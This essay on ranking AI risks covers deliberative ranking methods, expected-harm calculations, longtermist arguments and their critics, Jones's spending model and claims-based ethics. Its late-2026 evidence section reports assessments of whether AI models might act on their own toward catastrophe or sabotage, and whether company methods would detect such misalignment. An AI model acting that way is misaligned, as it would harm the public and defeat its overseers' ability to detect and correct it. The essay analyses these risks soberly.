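Experts and the public can also disagree because they care about different things. In a comparison Flynn describes, 40 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while 15 risk experts ranked it 20th. The members ranked X-rays 22nd, and the experts ranked them seventh. The members may have known less about the deaths each one causes, or they may have cared more about whether people can choose to avoid a risk. More information would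 correct only the disagreement that comes from a lack of knowledge.

### Ranking after discussion

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method that tries to separate these two causes. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) criticized earlier exercises for describing risks inconsistently, making them hard to compare, and never testing whether the rankings were valid or reproducible.

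In their method, experts first write a summary sheet for each risk, using the same headings throughout, such as expected deaths, the worst plausible event and the quality of the science. Participants read the sheets and rank the risks alone. They then say how much each heading matters to them, and the organisers use those answers to calculate a second ranking. Participants can see where the two rankings differ and think about why. After that they discuss the risks, agree on a group ranking, and rank the risks alone again, so that anyone who went along with the group can dissent.

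*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked dangers to students at an imaginary school. The managers' own rankings were reasonably consistent with the calculated ones, and most managers were satisfied with the process. They produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which headings mattered most. Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of risks with highly variable outcomes.

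*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations*, a 2019 paper by RAND, a US research institute, compared deliberative workshops with a nationally representative survey on homeland security. It found that deliberation produced better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias. But such workshops are small, so a government may have to choose between hearing from a few people who have studied the risks and hearing from many who haven't.

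Discussion doesn't remove every disagreement about rare catastrophes. Twenty-six members of the American public, working in three groups, used the method in 2012 to rank ten hazards. All three groups put pandemic flu first or second, but they ranked a nuclear attack by terrorists first, third and sixth. Participants disagreed about how likely such an attack was, and the estimates on the summary sheets covered too wide a range to settle the question.

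A summary sheet on extinction from AI would have the same problem, because superforecasters and AI experts give very different estimates. The organisers could print both groups' figures and explain the disagreement. They could also add a heading for how much harm a year's delay would do, which the original method lacked, so that participants would at least see information about urgency when they ranked the risks.

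## Ranking risks by expected harm

A summary sheet can list the deaths to expect from an AI risk and the harm a year's delay would do. On one normative account, the *expected-harm account*, such figures largely settle the ranking, whatever people prefer after reading them. This account ranks measures against AI risks by how much expected harm they remove per unit of effort, such as a dollar or an hour of work. The risk whose best measure removes the most expected harm per unit comes first.

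> Harm removed per dollar = [(p₁ − q₁) × h₁ + (p₂ − q₂) × h₂ + …] ÷ cost

Here p is the probability of a harm without the measure, q is its probability with the measure, and h is how bad the harm would be. The sum covers every harm that the measure affects. Officials can find a measure's urgency by comparing the sum if the measure starts now with the sum if it starts next year.

The probabilities, the cost and the number of people who would die or lose money are matters of fact, though they may be uncertain. Setting h requires a value judgment, because it means putting deaths, lost savings and unfair decisions into a common unit. Multiplying h by a probability requires another, because it treats a 1% chance of a million deaths as being as bad as 10,000 certain deaths.

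Suppose $10 million could pay for audits that prevent 20,000 wrongful loan refusals. The same money could instead pay for checks on synthetic DNA orders, which would cut the chance of a pandemic that kills 5 million people from 1% to 0.9%. The checks would prevent 5,000 expected deaths, so the audits come first only if four wrongful refusals are worse than one death, which hardly anyone believes. If the checks were a thousand times less effective, they would prevent five expected deaths. The audits would then come first only if 4,000 wrongful refusals are worse than one death, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

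### Judging safety work on its merits

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini apply this approach to research. They define AI safety as any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so a project on biased lending belongs to the field as much as one on rogue superintelligence. They imagine three research communities. The first favours whichever projects it expects to reduce harm most, the second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third accepts only engineering methods. They expect the first to prevent the most harm, because the other two rule out good projects before comparing them.

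They also see practical reasons not to begin with catastrophe. Language models can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data, so research on one problem may help with the other. Researchers can also test a method much more easily on an existing system. Claiming that the method will prevent a future catastrophe also requires assuming that future systems will resemble today's.

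The comparison between the three communities is true almost by definition if researchers can tell which projects will reduce harm most. If they can't, a group that specialises in one neglected danger might achieve more than a group that compares all the dangers badly.

This approach can still put work on catastrophe first, but only if the expected harm justifies it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it doesn't. They offer no calculation and no rule for weighing one kind of harm against another, so two people could both follow their advice and rank the loan audits and the DNA checks in opposite orders. They also accept that some moral questions about AI have little to do with harm. For example, even if a software company's loan decisions are accurate, someone might ask what gives it the right to make them, and counting harms wouldn't answer that.

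### Big bang, low bar

Price sums up a basic rule of risk management as "big bang, low bar": the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. The expected-harm account explains why. Suppose people may ignore any risk that carries less than one expected death. They could then ignore an accident that would kill seven people if its probability were below 1 in 7. Extinction would kill about eight billion, so they could ignore it only if its probability were below 1 in 8 billion.

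Seven people died when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Engineers at the company that supplied seals for its booster rockets had argued for hours against launching in freezing weather. NASA officials objected to their advice, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management later said it had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

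Price suggests a much stricter standard for AI that could threaten the whole species. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He concludes that the burden of proof falls on people who want to set existential risk aside, including experts, because their being wrong would do far more damage.

This is a good argument for taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that the risk should rank first. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone also meets the threshold for attention, so astronomers should look out for one, yet few people would rank asteroids above heart disease. Risks B and C in the worked example meet the threshold equally easily, although C can wait. Price wants one research community to deal with short-term and long-term risks together, and he doesn't claim that extinction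 should rank first.

How much evidence we should require before taking a precaution also depends on the precaution's downsides. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency departments accept many false alarms about heart attacks, while criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is worse. Reading a warning about AI takes little effort. Halting AI development for ten years could lead to the deaths of patients whom new treatments would have saved, so a government would need much stronger evidence before doing it.

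### Everyone who might ever live

Longtermists argue that existential risk does deserve first place. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. Applied to AI, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The future could contain an enormous number of people.
2. An existential catastrophe would end that future, or leave it much worse for as long as it lasted.
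3. People can do things now that make such a catastrophe slightly less likely.
4. A life matters equally whenever someone lives it, and the value of lives adds up.
5. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.
6. So the best work on existential risk does far more good than any work that helps only people in the near future.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes a famous illustration from Nick Bostrom in 2013. If a billion people live on Earth at any given time for the next billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would therefore be worth at least 100 million lives.

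Greaves and MacAskill also take cost into account, comparing work on existential risk with mosquito nets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen work would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or one in a trillion for every $100. On their main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, $100 saves a trillion lives on average. On their most cautious estimate of 10¹⁴, it saves 100, which is still 4,000 times as many as the nets. Few measures against fraud or bias save more lives per dollar than mosquito nets, so nearly every present harm from AI would rank far below extinction.

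The fourth premise is moral, and small changes to it make a great difference. If people valued each year's lives 1% less than the previous year's, a life a thousand years from now would count for about 1/23,000 of a life today. Greaves and MacAskill agree that even this modest discount would defeat their argument, but most moral philosophers reject such discounting. Other critics deny that anything is lost if happy people never come into existence. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI takeover could leave a vast population living badly rather than no population at all, and most theories of value would count that as a loss.

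Even if all six steps are right, they establish only which option is best. Greaves and MacAskill think people ought to choose it when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is fairly small and nobody has to violate a serious moral constraint. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that such constraints, and people's freedom to pursue their own lives, become insignificant when the stakes are high. A government could therefore accept the whole calculation and still believe that its first duty is to protect its own citizens from fraud.

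### How long humanity can expect to last

Thorstad grants the longtermists their moral assumptions but disputes their figures. His first objection is that humanity has to survive every century in turn. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)ᴺ. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, humanity would need to get the risk below about two in a million per century and keep it there. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%. Bostrom's tiny reduction applies to the total risk over a billion years, and most of that risk is outside the control of anyone alive now.

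If the risk of extinction were 20% a century, humanity would last only five more centuries on average. With 10 billion lives in each, preventing extinction this century would save 50 billion lives, not 10¹⁴. The more likely it is that something else will kill everyone soon afterwards, the less anyone gains by preventing one catastrophe. People often stress the importance of existential risk by arguing that humanity faces many grave dangers, but this can weaken the case for preventing any one of them.

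Thorstad applies this to a proposal to spend $250 billion on protection against biological threats. In one of the proposal's models, the spending would cost $18–50 for each year of life saved. When he assumed a 20% risk of extinction each century and a reduction in biological risk only in this century, the cost rose to $35,000–100,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

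His other main objection is that longtermists often estimate future population from how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, rather than from how many children people are likely to have, as demographers do. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries. If the world settled at about 1.66 births per woman, only 20–30 billion more people would ever be born, even if nothing else threatened humanity.

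These corrections greatly reduce the number of lives that $100 of AI safety work could be expected to save. The table keeps Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $100 lowers the risk by one part in a trillion, and changes only the number of lives at stake.

| Lives at stake | Number | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion |
| Their most cautious estimate | 10¹⁴ | 100 |
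| 10 billion a century, with a 20% risk in each | 50 billion | 0.05 |
| Future births if birth rates stay low | 25 billion | 0.025 |
| People alive today | 8 billion | 0.008 |
| *Mosquito nets, for comparison* | | *0.025* |

If birth rates are low, AI safety work is about as good as mosquito nets, rather than thousands of times better. If even fewer people are counted, the ranking depends on the facts about AI. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% instead of 0.1%, and the work is just as effective, every figure for AI safety work is ten times higher, and the work is better than the nets even if only people alive today count.

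Longtermists can reply that the risk Thorstad describes won't stay constant. Their *time of perils* hypothesis is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk of extinction will fall almost to zero and stay there. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the hypothesis doesn't need to be likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after avoiding this catastrophe. Together, these two chances divide the value of preventing extinction by 100. Even with the cautious figure of 10¹⁴ lives, $100 would then save one life on average, 40 times as many lives per dollar as the nets. The essay treats falling birth rates the same way, since even a 1% chance of a huge population is worth a great deal.

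This reply shows that Thorstad can't defeat the argument just by describing a likely future in which few people are born. He would have to show that a future with very many people is extremely unlikely. However, the case for first place now needs more assumptions. One reader commented under the essay that it depends on technology powerful enough to eliminate every other danger, which is harder to persuade funders of than the claim that AI might kill people. Thorstad also argues that if earlier calculations overlooked three important factors, later ones have probably overlooked others, and nobody knows in which direction those would change the answer.

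### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The longtermist reply gives most of the weight to futures that may well never happen. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice that makes this uncomfortable. One option saves a thousand lives for certain. The other has a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸) lives and otherwise saves nobody. The gamble saves a million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the certain option, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone else.

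Bostrom's comic story "Pascal's Mugging" illustrates the same difficulty. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts. Similarly, someone who always maximized expected value could give all the money for fighting AI fraud to anyone who described a terrible enough catastrophe, however unlikely it seemed.

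Philosophers call the willingness to accept such gambles *fanaticism*. It is the view that for any certain benefit, however good, and any probability, however small, some prize is large enough to make a gamble on it at that probability the better option. Wilkinson (*In defense of fanaticism*, 2020) agrees that this sounds absurd but argues that rejecting it is worse. He doesn't assume that people should maximize expected value, so his arguments also apply to those who doubt that they should.

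One argument proceeds by small steps. A 99% chance of saving ten lives seems better than saving one life for certain. Each further step cuts the chance by 1% of its current value and multiplies the number of lives by ten, which again seems better. After about 2,750 steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a trillion. Someone who prefers the new option at every step but would still rather save one life for certain than take the final gamble has inconsistent preferences. To avoid this, they have to reject a step because ten times as many lives doesn't make up for a slightly lower chance, and no step looks like a good place to stop.

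Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on how much value the world can contain, so that each extra life adds less when there are already many. But then the value of a gamble depends on how close the world is to the ceiling, and therefore on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt. It is hard to believe that a minister choosing between measures against fraud and pandemics should first have to find that out. Philosophers have disputed this argument too, and Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends it against their objections.

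Wilkinson also warns against relying on intuition about small probabilities. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. People who reason this poorly about small probabilities may be wrong to find fanaticism absurd. But they may be just as bad at estimating those probabilities, and a fanatic's decisions depend on accurate estimates.

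A government choosing between AI risks may not have to settle this. Price replies to the mugging objection by arguing that the probabilities of disaster that experts give for AI are far from tiny. He is right about the probability of the catastrophe, but the objection also applies to the probability that a particular measure prevents it, which can be much smaller. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe. That is ten times the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, which people consider large enough to wear a helmet. A donor who gives $10,000 has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. If everyone ignored chances that small, 100,000 donors might each keep their $10,000, and nobody would pay for the billion-dollar programme.

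### What a 1% risk of death is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, gives preventing an AI catastrophe high priority while counting only people alive today. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts with the value US agencies place on a statistical life, which he puts at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. This is more than the country's yearly output per person, about $85,000, but the spending would protect the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the catastrophe might happen, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year.

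That would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk. Jones therefore multiplies three factors to find how much society should spend on reducing the risk for every dollar it spends on consumption:

> effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of a life = 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%

The first 0.01 means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. The second 0.01 is the 1% risk of extinction. The 180 is the value of an American life, at $10 million, in years of average consumption. The first two factors are matters of fact, and the third contains the value judgement. Jones regards all three figures as cautious.

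His full model assumes that further spending achieves less and less. In its main version, half of the 1% risk cannot be removed, and spending a year's national income would remove half of the rest. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4% of national income to limit Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

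The answer varies widely with the assumptions. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different figures, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of national income. In a third of the runs, though, the best policy was to spend nothing. That happens if the risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is one-fifth as effective as in the main version.

Jones's conclusion rests partly on people's preferences, because the value of a statistical life is estimated from what they pay for safety. Catastrophe ranks far higher by this measure than it does in stated worries. Few of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, named existential risk as their main worry. People can worry little about extinction and still pay for safety at a rate that would justify enormous spending to reduce a 1% risk.

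They aren't necessarily inconsistent, because Jones takes the 1% from experts and not from the people whose preferences he uses. Someone who thinks the risk is zero would reasonably pay nothing to reduce it. A value based on very small risks also may not apply to a risk of 1%. A person who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death values their life at $10 million, but may have no way to find $100,000 to avoid a chance a thousand times as large. Jones's model partly allows for this by making each further cut in consumption more painful than the last.

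Jones's method also gives a rough estimate of how large a present harm would have to be to match $100,000 a person. AI fraud, for example, would have to cost the average American $10,000 a year for ten years. Fraud that cost much less could still rank first if it were far easier to reduce.

A measure that slows AI can also cause deaths by delaying medical advances. Slides by Jones (2025) summarise a separate model, in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People with little aversion to risk would accept a 33% chance of extinction, while more cautious people would accept 2% or less, because extra wealth means less to those who already live well. If AI also halved death rates, even the more cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%. In this model, a death from cancer counts the same as a death from AI. Anyone who thinks extinction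 is worse than the same number of separate deaths would accept a much lower risk.

### How likely a catastrophe looks in late 2026

By late 2026 there was more evidence about the probabilities, some of it from AI companies, but it didn't all point the same way. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but said the evidence could still support the lower rating. The company also assessed the risks of automated AI research and of chemical and biological weapons (*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*).

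METR, a group that tests AI models, published a review of the misalignment rating in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

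If METR is right, today's low risk is a poor guide to the risk from the next models, because the models' limited ability protects people only until they improve.

A trial published in February 2026 gives some reassurance about biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al.) studied 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than a test of what a chatbot knows, because the participants had to do the work themselves. It should lower estimates of how much a beginner could have done with the AI of mid-2025. It provides much less evidence about trained biologists or the stronger models released since. A trial of this size could also miss a modest effect, which would still matter to the expected harm because a pandemic could kill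 millions.

Arvind Narayanan, one of the three critics who questioned the urgency of the extinction statement in 2023, later developed a broader case for lower estimates with Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. That would give people time to notice problems and respond. They would rather make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

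Todd noted that AI has not yet had a large effect on output and employment, which fits this view. But some catastrophes don't depend on adoption by slow-moving organisations. A terrorist group could misuse a model in the month of its release, even if banks and hospitals hadn't yet learned to use it.

No evidence available in late 2026 can distinguish a 1% risk of extinction from a 0.1% risk. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that when people can't tell which measures are worth funding, they can fund research to find out. If the other assumptions in Jones's main model are right, a government that learned which figure was correct would know whether to spend nearly a sixth of national income on reducing the risk, or nothing.

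## Ranking risks by the strength of each person's claim

Jones and the longtermists both add together losses that fall on different people, although no single person suffers the total. Some philosophers reject this step and defend a rival normative view, the *claims account*. They compare the people affected one at a time and rank first the risk that gives someone the strongest claim to protection or help. A person's claim is stronger if they have more to lose, if they are already worse off, or if somebody is wronging them.

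The best-known version is *contractualism*, which Scanlon set out in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. It holds, roughly, that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each objection to a principle has to rest on how the principle would affect one individual, so people can't add up many small objections to make a large one. In Scanlon's example, equipment has fallen on a technician at a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting its broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks it should, however many people are watching, because each viewer would lose only a few minutes of football.

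Richard Chappell (2025) draws the opposite conclusion in *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons*. He argues that separate people have independent value, so five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks numbers never matter. But many claims theorists would also save five people from death rather than one. They can say that one death on each side balances out, and that the other four people could reasonably object if their lives made no difference to the decision.

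### Twenty dollars or a life

A regulator might have the money for only one of two measures. The first would stop an AI billing system from overcharging ten million customers by $20 each. The second would correct a hospital program that would otherwise kill ten patients with a rare condition.

The overcharging costs customers a total of $200 million. At $13 million a life, a little below the US Department of Transportation's figure, the ten deaths count as a loss of $130 million. Someone who ranks the problems by total harm would therefore fix the billing system first. A claims theorist would compare each customer's $20 with a patient's life, find that no customer's claim is nearly as strong, and fix the hospital program first.

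The choice is harder if the ten victims will come from the same ten million customers and nobody can tell which ones. Each customer then has a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A value of $13 million a life implies that people would pay about $13 to remove a risk of that size, so each customer would rather have the $20. The regulator could justify the billing measure to every customer in advance, but ten of them would still die. Claims theorists disagree about whether a justification in advance is enough.

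### The worse off and the wronged

The philosopher Derek Parfit's *priority view* holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well off other people are. He compared this to altitude, since people high on a mountain would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived below them. On this view, a scam that takes $2,000 from a cleaner with $3,000 in savings is worse than one that takes $2,000 from a surgeon with $3 million.

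Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, compares two accounts of what makes a claim strong. On both, the cleaner's claim depends on what she stands to lose and how badly off she is. On the competing claims view, it also depends on how she compares with the other people who need the regulator's help, so the surgeon's wealth strengthens the cleaner's claim.

An official can give priority to the worse off and still add up losses across people. If the ten million overcharged customers were poor, the official could count each dollar three times, and the total would rise from $200 million to the equivalent of $600 million. The expected-harm formula can include this priority through a higher value of h for people who are worse off. Only comparing people's losses one by one keeps many small losses from outweighing a death.

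The strength of a person's claim also depends on who causes the loss. A flood and a faulty benefits program might each leave a family without money for food. Strangers have some duty to help in both cases, but the agency that runs the program has a stronger duty because the agency itself is causing the loss.

The strength of a person's claim may also differ from how much worse off the person is overall. In his 1996 lecture, Scanlon argued that moral arguments generally use measures of well-being that already reflect what people owe one another. Rawls, for instance, measured people's shares by goods such as income, liberties and the social bases of self-respect, because he thought basic institutions were responsible for providing them. A translator who loses her disability payments to a software error and a chess player who despairs because machines play better might be equally unhappy, but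 the state owes the translator her payments and has no duty to protect the chess player from better opponents.

### When smaller claims add up

A strict one-by-one comparison would require the hard choice of saving one person from death before saving a thousand people from being bedridden for life, since none of the thousand stands to lose as much.

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a compromise called Aggregate Relevant Claims. An official first finds the strongest claim, then decides which competing claims are strong enough to be relevant to it. She adds up only the relevant claims, giving more weight to stronger ones, and satisfies the group of claims with the larger sum. Under this rule, enough cases of being bedridden can outweigh one death, but no number of very minor harms can.

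Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, decides which claims are relevant by asking whether one could sympathise with a person's wish to put her own claim before the strongest competing one. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, turns this idea into a test of whether a person would be allowed to refuse the smaller harm if suffering it were the only way to save a stranger from the larger one. She may refuse to spend the rest of her life in bed to save a stranger, but she may not refuse to put up with a sore throat or lose $20.

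In a survey that Voorhoeve reports, a substantial majority shared both of the judgements that the compromise is meant to explain. That is useful evidence about clear cases, but it doesn't show where the boundary lies between irrelevant and relevant losses. If the overcharge rose from $20 to $20,000, the customers' losses would have to become relevant at some point. One more dollar each would then take ten million people's losses from counting for nothing against a death to outweighing thousands of deaths, which is hard to justify.

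### Oregon's tooth caps

In 1990, officials in Oregon learned how the public might react to a ranking based on totals. The state wanted to offer public health insurance to more people on low incomes by covering fewer treatments. A commission used values from a survey of residents to estimate how much each treatment would improve a patient's health, then multiplied that by how long the improvement would last. It ranked the treatments by their cost per unit of health gained.

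The first list ranked capping a tooth above surgery for appendicitis, which can be fatal without the operation. The surgery cost about $5,700, roughly 150 times as much as a cap, which cost about $38. By the commission's estimates, the surgery did slightly less than 150 times as much good, so the cap ranked narrowly higher. The state withdrew the list after widespread criticism, and the commission revised its priorities to take other social values into account.

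Supporters of cost-effectiveness can reply that the commission's data were crude and that better figures would have moved appendicitis up. They may be right, but even with perfect data, some number of tooth caps would equal one life, and a claims theorist would say that no number should. Similarly, an AI regulator who ranked chatbot errors by total harm could place millions of trivial mistakes above a few fatal ones.

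### The rule of rescue

Much of the reaction in Oregon fits what the ethicist Albert Jonsen called the *rule of rescue*, the strong urge to save identifiable people from imminent death whatever the cost. The urge looks like a bias when it leads a government to spend millions on rescuing one trapped miner but refuse a cheaper safety measure that would have saved several people. Those people's deaths are just as real, even though nobody could have known beforehand who they would be.

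Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, gives a case that helps show when there is a reason for the urge. A doctor has five doses of medicine. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five to survive. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the disease and die unless each is vaccinated with one dose.

Before the event, Bernard faces almost certain death and each of the others faces a 20% chance of it. Judged by these risks (*ex ante*), his claim is about five times as strong as any of theirs, which is a reason to rescue him. Judged by who would actually suffer in each outcome (*ex post*), the two sides' claims are equal, because one person dies either way. Someone who takes the *ex post* view should therefore be indifferent, and would regard a preference for Bernard as a bias.

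Even when claims are judged before the event, the reason to help Bernard is his high risk, not that the doctor knows his name. An AI company is biased on either view if it rushes to help a fraud victim who has appeared on television but keeps an equally desperate one waiting.

### People with definite claims now

The claims account most clearly supports work on some present harms. Suppose software wrongly marks a woman as a fraudster, her housing benefit stops, and she will lose her home on Friday. Her loss is large and almost certain, she was already badly off, and her own government is wronging her. Her case is urgent both in the philosophers' sense and in the sense that she would lose a lot by delay.

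A schoolgirl whose classmates share AI-generated sexual images of her also has a strong claim. An official adding up harms across a country might rank her case low because there are few victims. On the claims account, the strength of her claim doesn't depend on the number of other victims or on the entertainment that thousands of other users get from the same image generator. This account makes sense of AlgorithmWatch's objection that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's rights.

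Some present harms give people only weak claims, as with the customers who lost $20. And a strong claim doesn't always have to be addressed first. To compare urgency, a claims theorist has to ask how much worse off each person would be if the measure started later.

Ranking risks by the strength of each person's claim requires information missing from most estimates of harm. In the worked example, delaying the measure against fraud for a year cost 50 units, or $50 million if a unit is a million dollars. That could be a loss of $100,000 for each of 500 pensioners or $5 for each of ten million people. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but the pensioners have far stronger claims.

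### A one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies

Suppose a government can either remove a 1-in-1,000 chance that AI kills all eight billion people or save one person from a separate 50% chance of death. The first option prevents eight million expected deaths, and the second prevents half of one.

Before the event, the lone person's claim is 500 times as strong as anybody else's, because a 50% risk is 500 times a risk of 0.1%. Comparing claims strictly one by one would therefore put the lone person first, even though the other measure prevents 16 million times as many expected deaths. Few people could accept that result. Claims theorists have tried to avoid it by judging claims after the event, by allowing claims to be added together to a limited extent, or by treating claims as only part of morality.

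If claims are judged after the event, a catastrophe would give eight billion people the strongest possible complaint, but somebody still has to decide how much to count a complaint that will probably never arise. Curran imagines a new flight path that would save many passengers time but create a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of an island. If the islander's possible death counted in full, no amount of convenience could justify the flights. The usual remedy is to discount each complaint by how unlikely it is. In a version of Bernard's case where there is only a 60% chance that one of the five healthy people falls ill, that person's complaint counts as 60% of a death.

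With this discount, the result depends on how the deaths would be distributed. We can compare the lone person with two groups of eight billion people, where each group faces eight million expected deaths.

| Who is at risk | What could happen | Strongest claim before the event | Strongest claim after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | A 50% chance that the person dies | 50% of a death | 50% of a death |
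| Eight billion people with separate risks | About eight million almost certainly die | 0.1% of a death | Almost a whole death |
| Eight billion people who share one risk | A 99.9% chance that nobody dies, and a 0.1% chance that everyone does | 0.1% of a death | 0.1% of a death |

Judging afterwards therefore supports action against dispersed dangers, such as an AI medical tool that makes separate fatal mistakes around the world. It doesn't help justify action against extinction, where everybody lives or everybody dies.

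Curran accepts this difference. In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or for AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, which would save 50 lives on average. But there is no outcome in which 50 people die, and if Arthur saves the patients, almost certainly nobody will die as a result. He could tell the ten patients that he had let them die to save 50 others only if the 100 million people faced separate risks.

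Her argument explains why two measures with equal expected deaths might deserve different treatment, but it works less well for large risks. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. If a measure could halve that, an official who chose it could truthfully tell the ten patients that everyone's risk of dying, including theirs, would otherwise have been at least 5 percentage points higher.

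### How small a risk can count

Limited aggregation, which adds up people's claims only if they are strong enough to be relevant to the competing claim, can also give catastrophes proper weight. If a claim based on a 0.1% risk is relevant to one based on a 50% risk, eight billion of the smaller claims would easily outweigh one of the larger.

Curran thinks that a claim to avoid a tiny risk is not relevant to another person's claim to live. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a dangerous road, and nobody else can help. If he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. Most people would say he has to cross, so his claim to avoid the risk is not relevant to the child's. In Arthur's case, the research would cut each person's risk by one in two million, and surely nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a risk that small.

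It is less clear whether people may refuse a risk of 1 in 1,000, which is 2,000 times as large. Many people would call someone a hero for accepting it to help a stranger. If people may refuse it, their claims are relevant and the measure against extinction comes first by a huge margin. So on this view, the ranking can depend on how far one measure lowers each person's risk, and estimates of this for AI vary widely. In Jones's main model, a decade of spending lowers everyone's risk by about 1 in 300. For Greaves and MacAskill, spending a billion dollars lowers it by 1 in 100,000.

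This makes the answer depend on how people divide up the funding. A government that paid for all of Jones's programme might reduce each person's risk enough to count. If thousands of donors each paid for a small part, every part might be too small to count, although together they would do the same good. It seems wrong for a programme's priority to depend on how many funders it has.

A critic could object that Curran applies the discount too early. If officials first asked which harms are relevant, death from AI would be relevant to death from disease, and they could then add up the 100 million deaths and discount the total. Curran replies that the islander's death would also count in full at the first stage, and would make the passengers' convenience irrelevant before anyone considered how unlikely the accident was. The method would support work on catastrophe, but it would also forbid almost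 every ordinary activity that carries a risk of death.

### Risks that everyone shares

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging each person's claim by their prospects before the outcome is known. He describes a virus that will kill a million children unless they have one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the second, so anyone who judges claims by outcomes would have to choose the first. A parent who thought only of their own child might well choose the second, and Frick thinks doctors can justify that choice to each child without adding up different children's claims.

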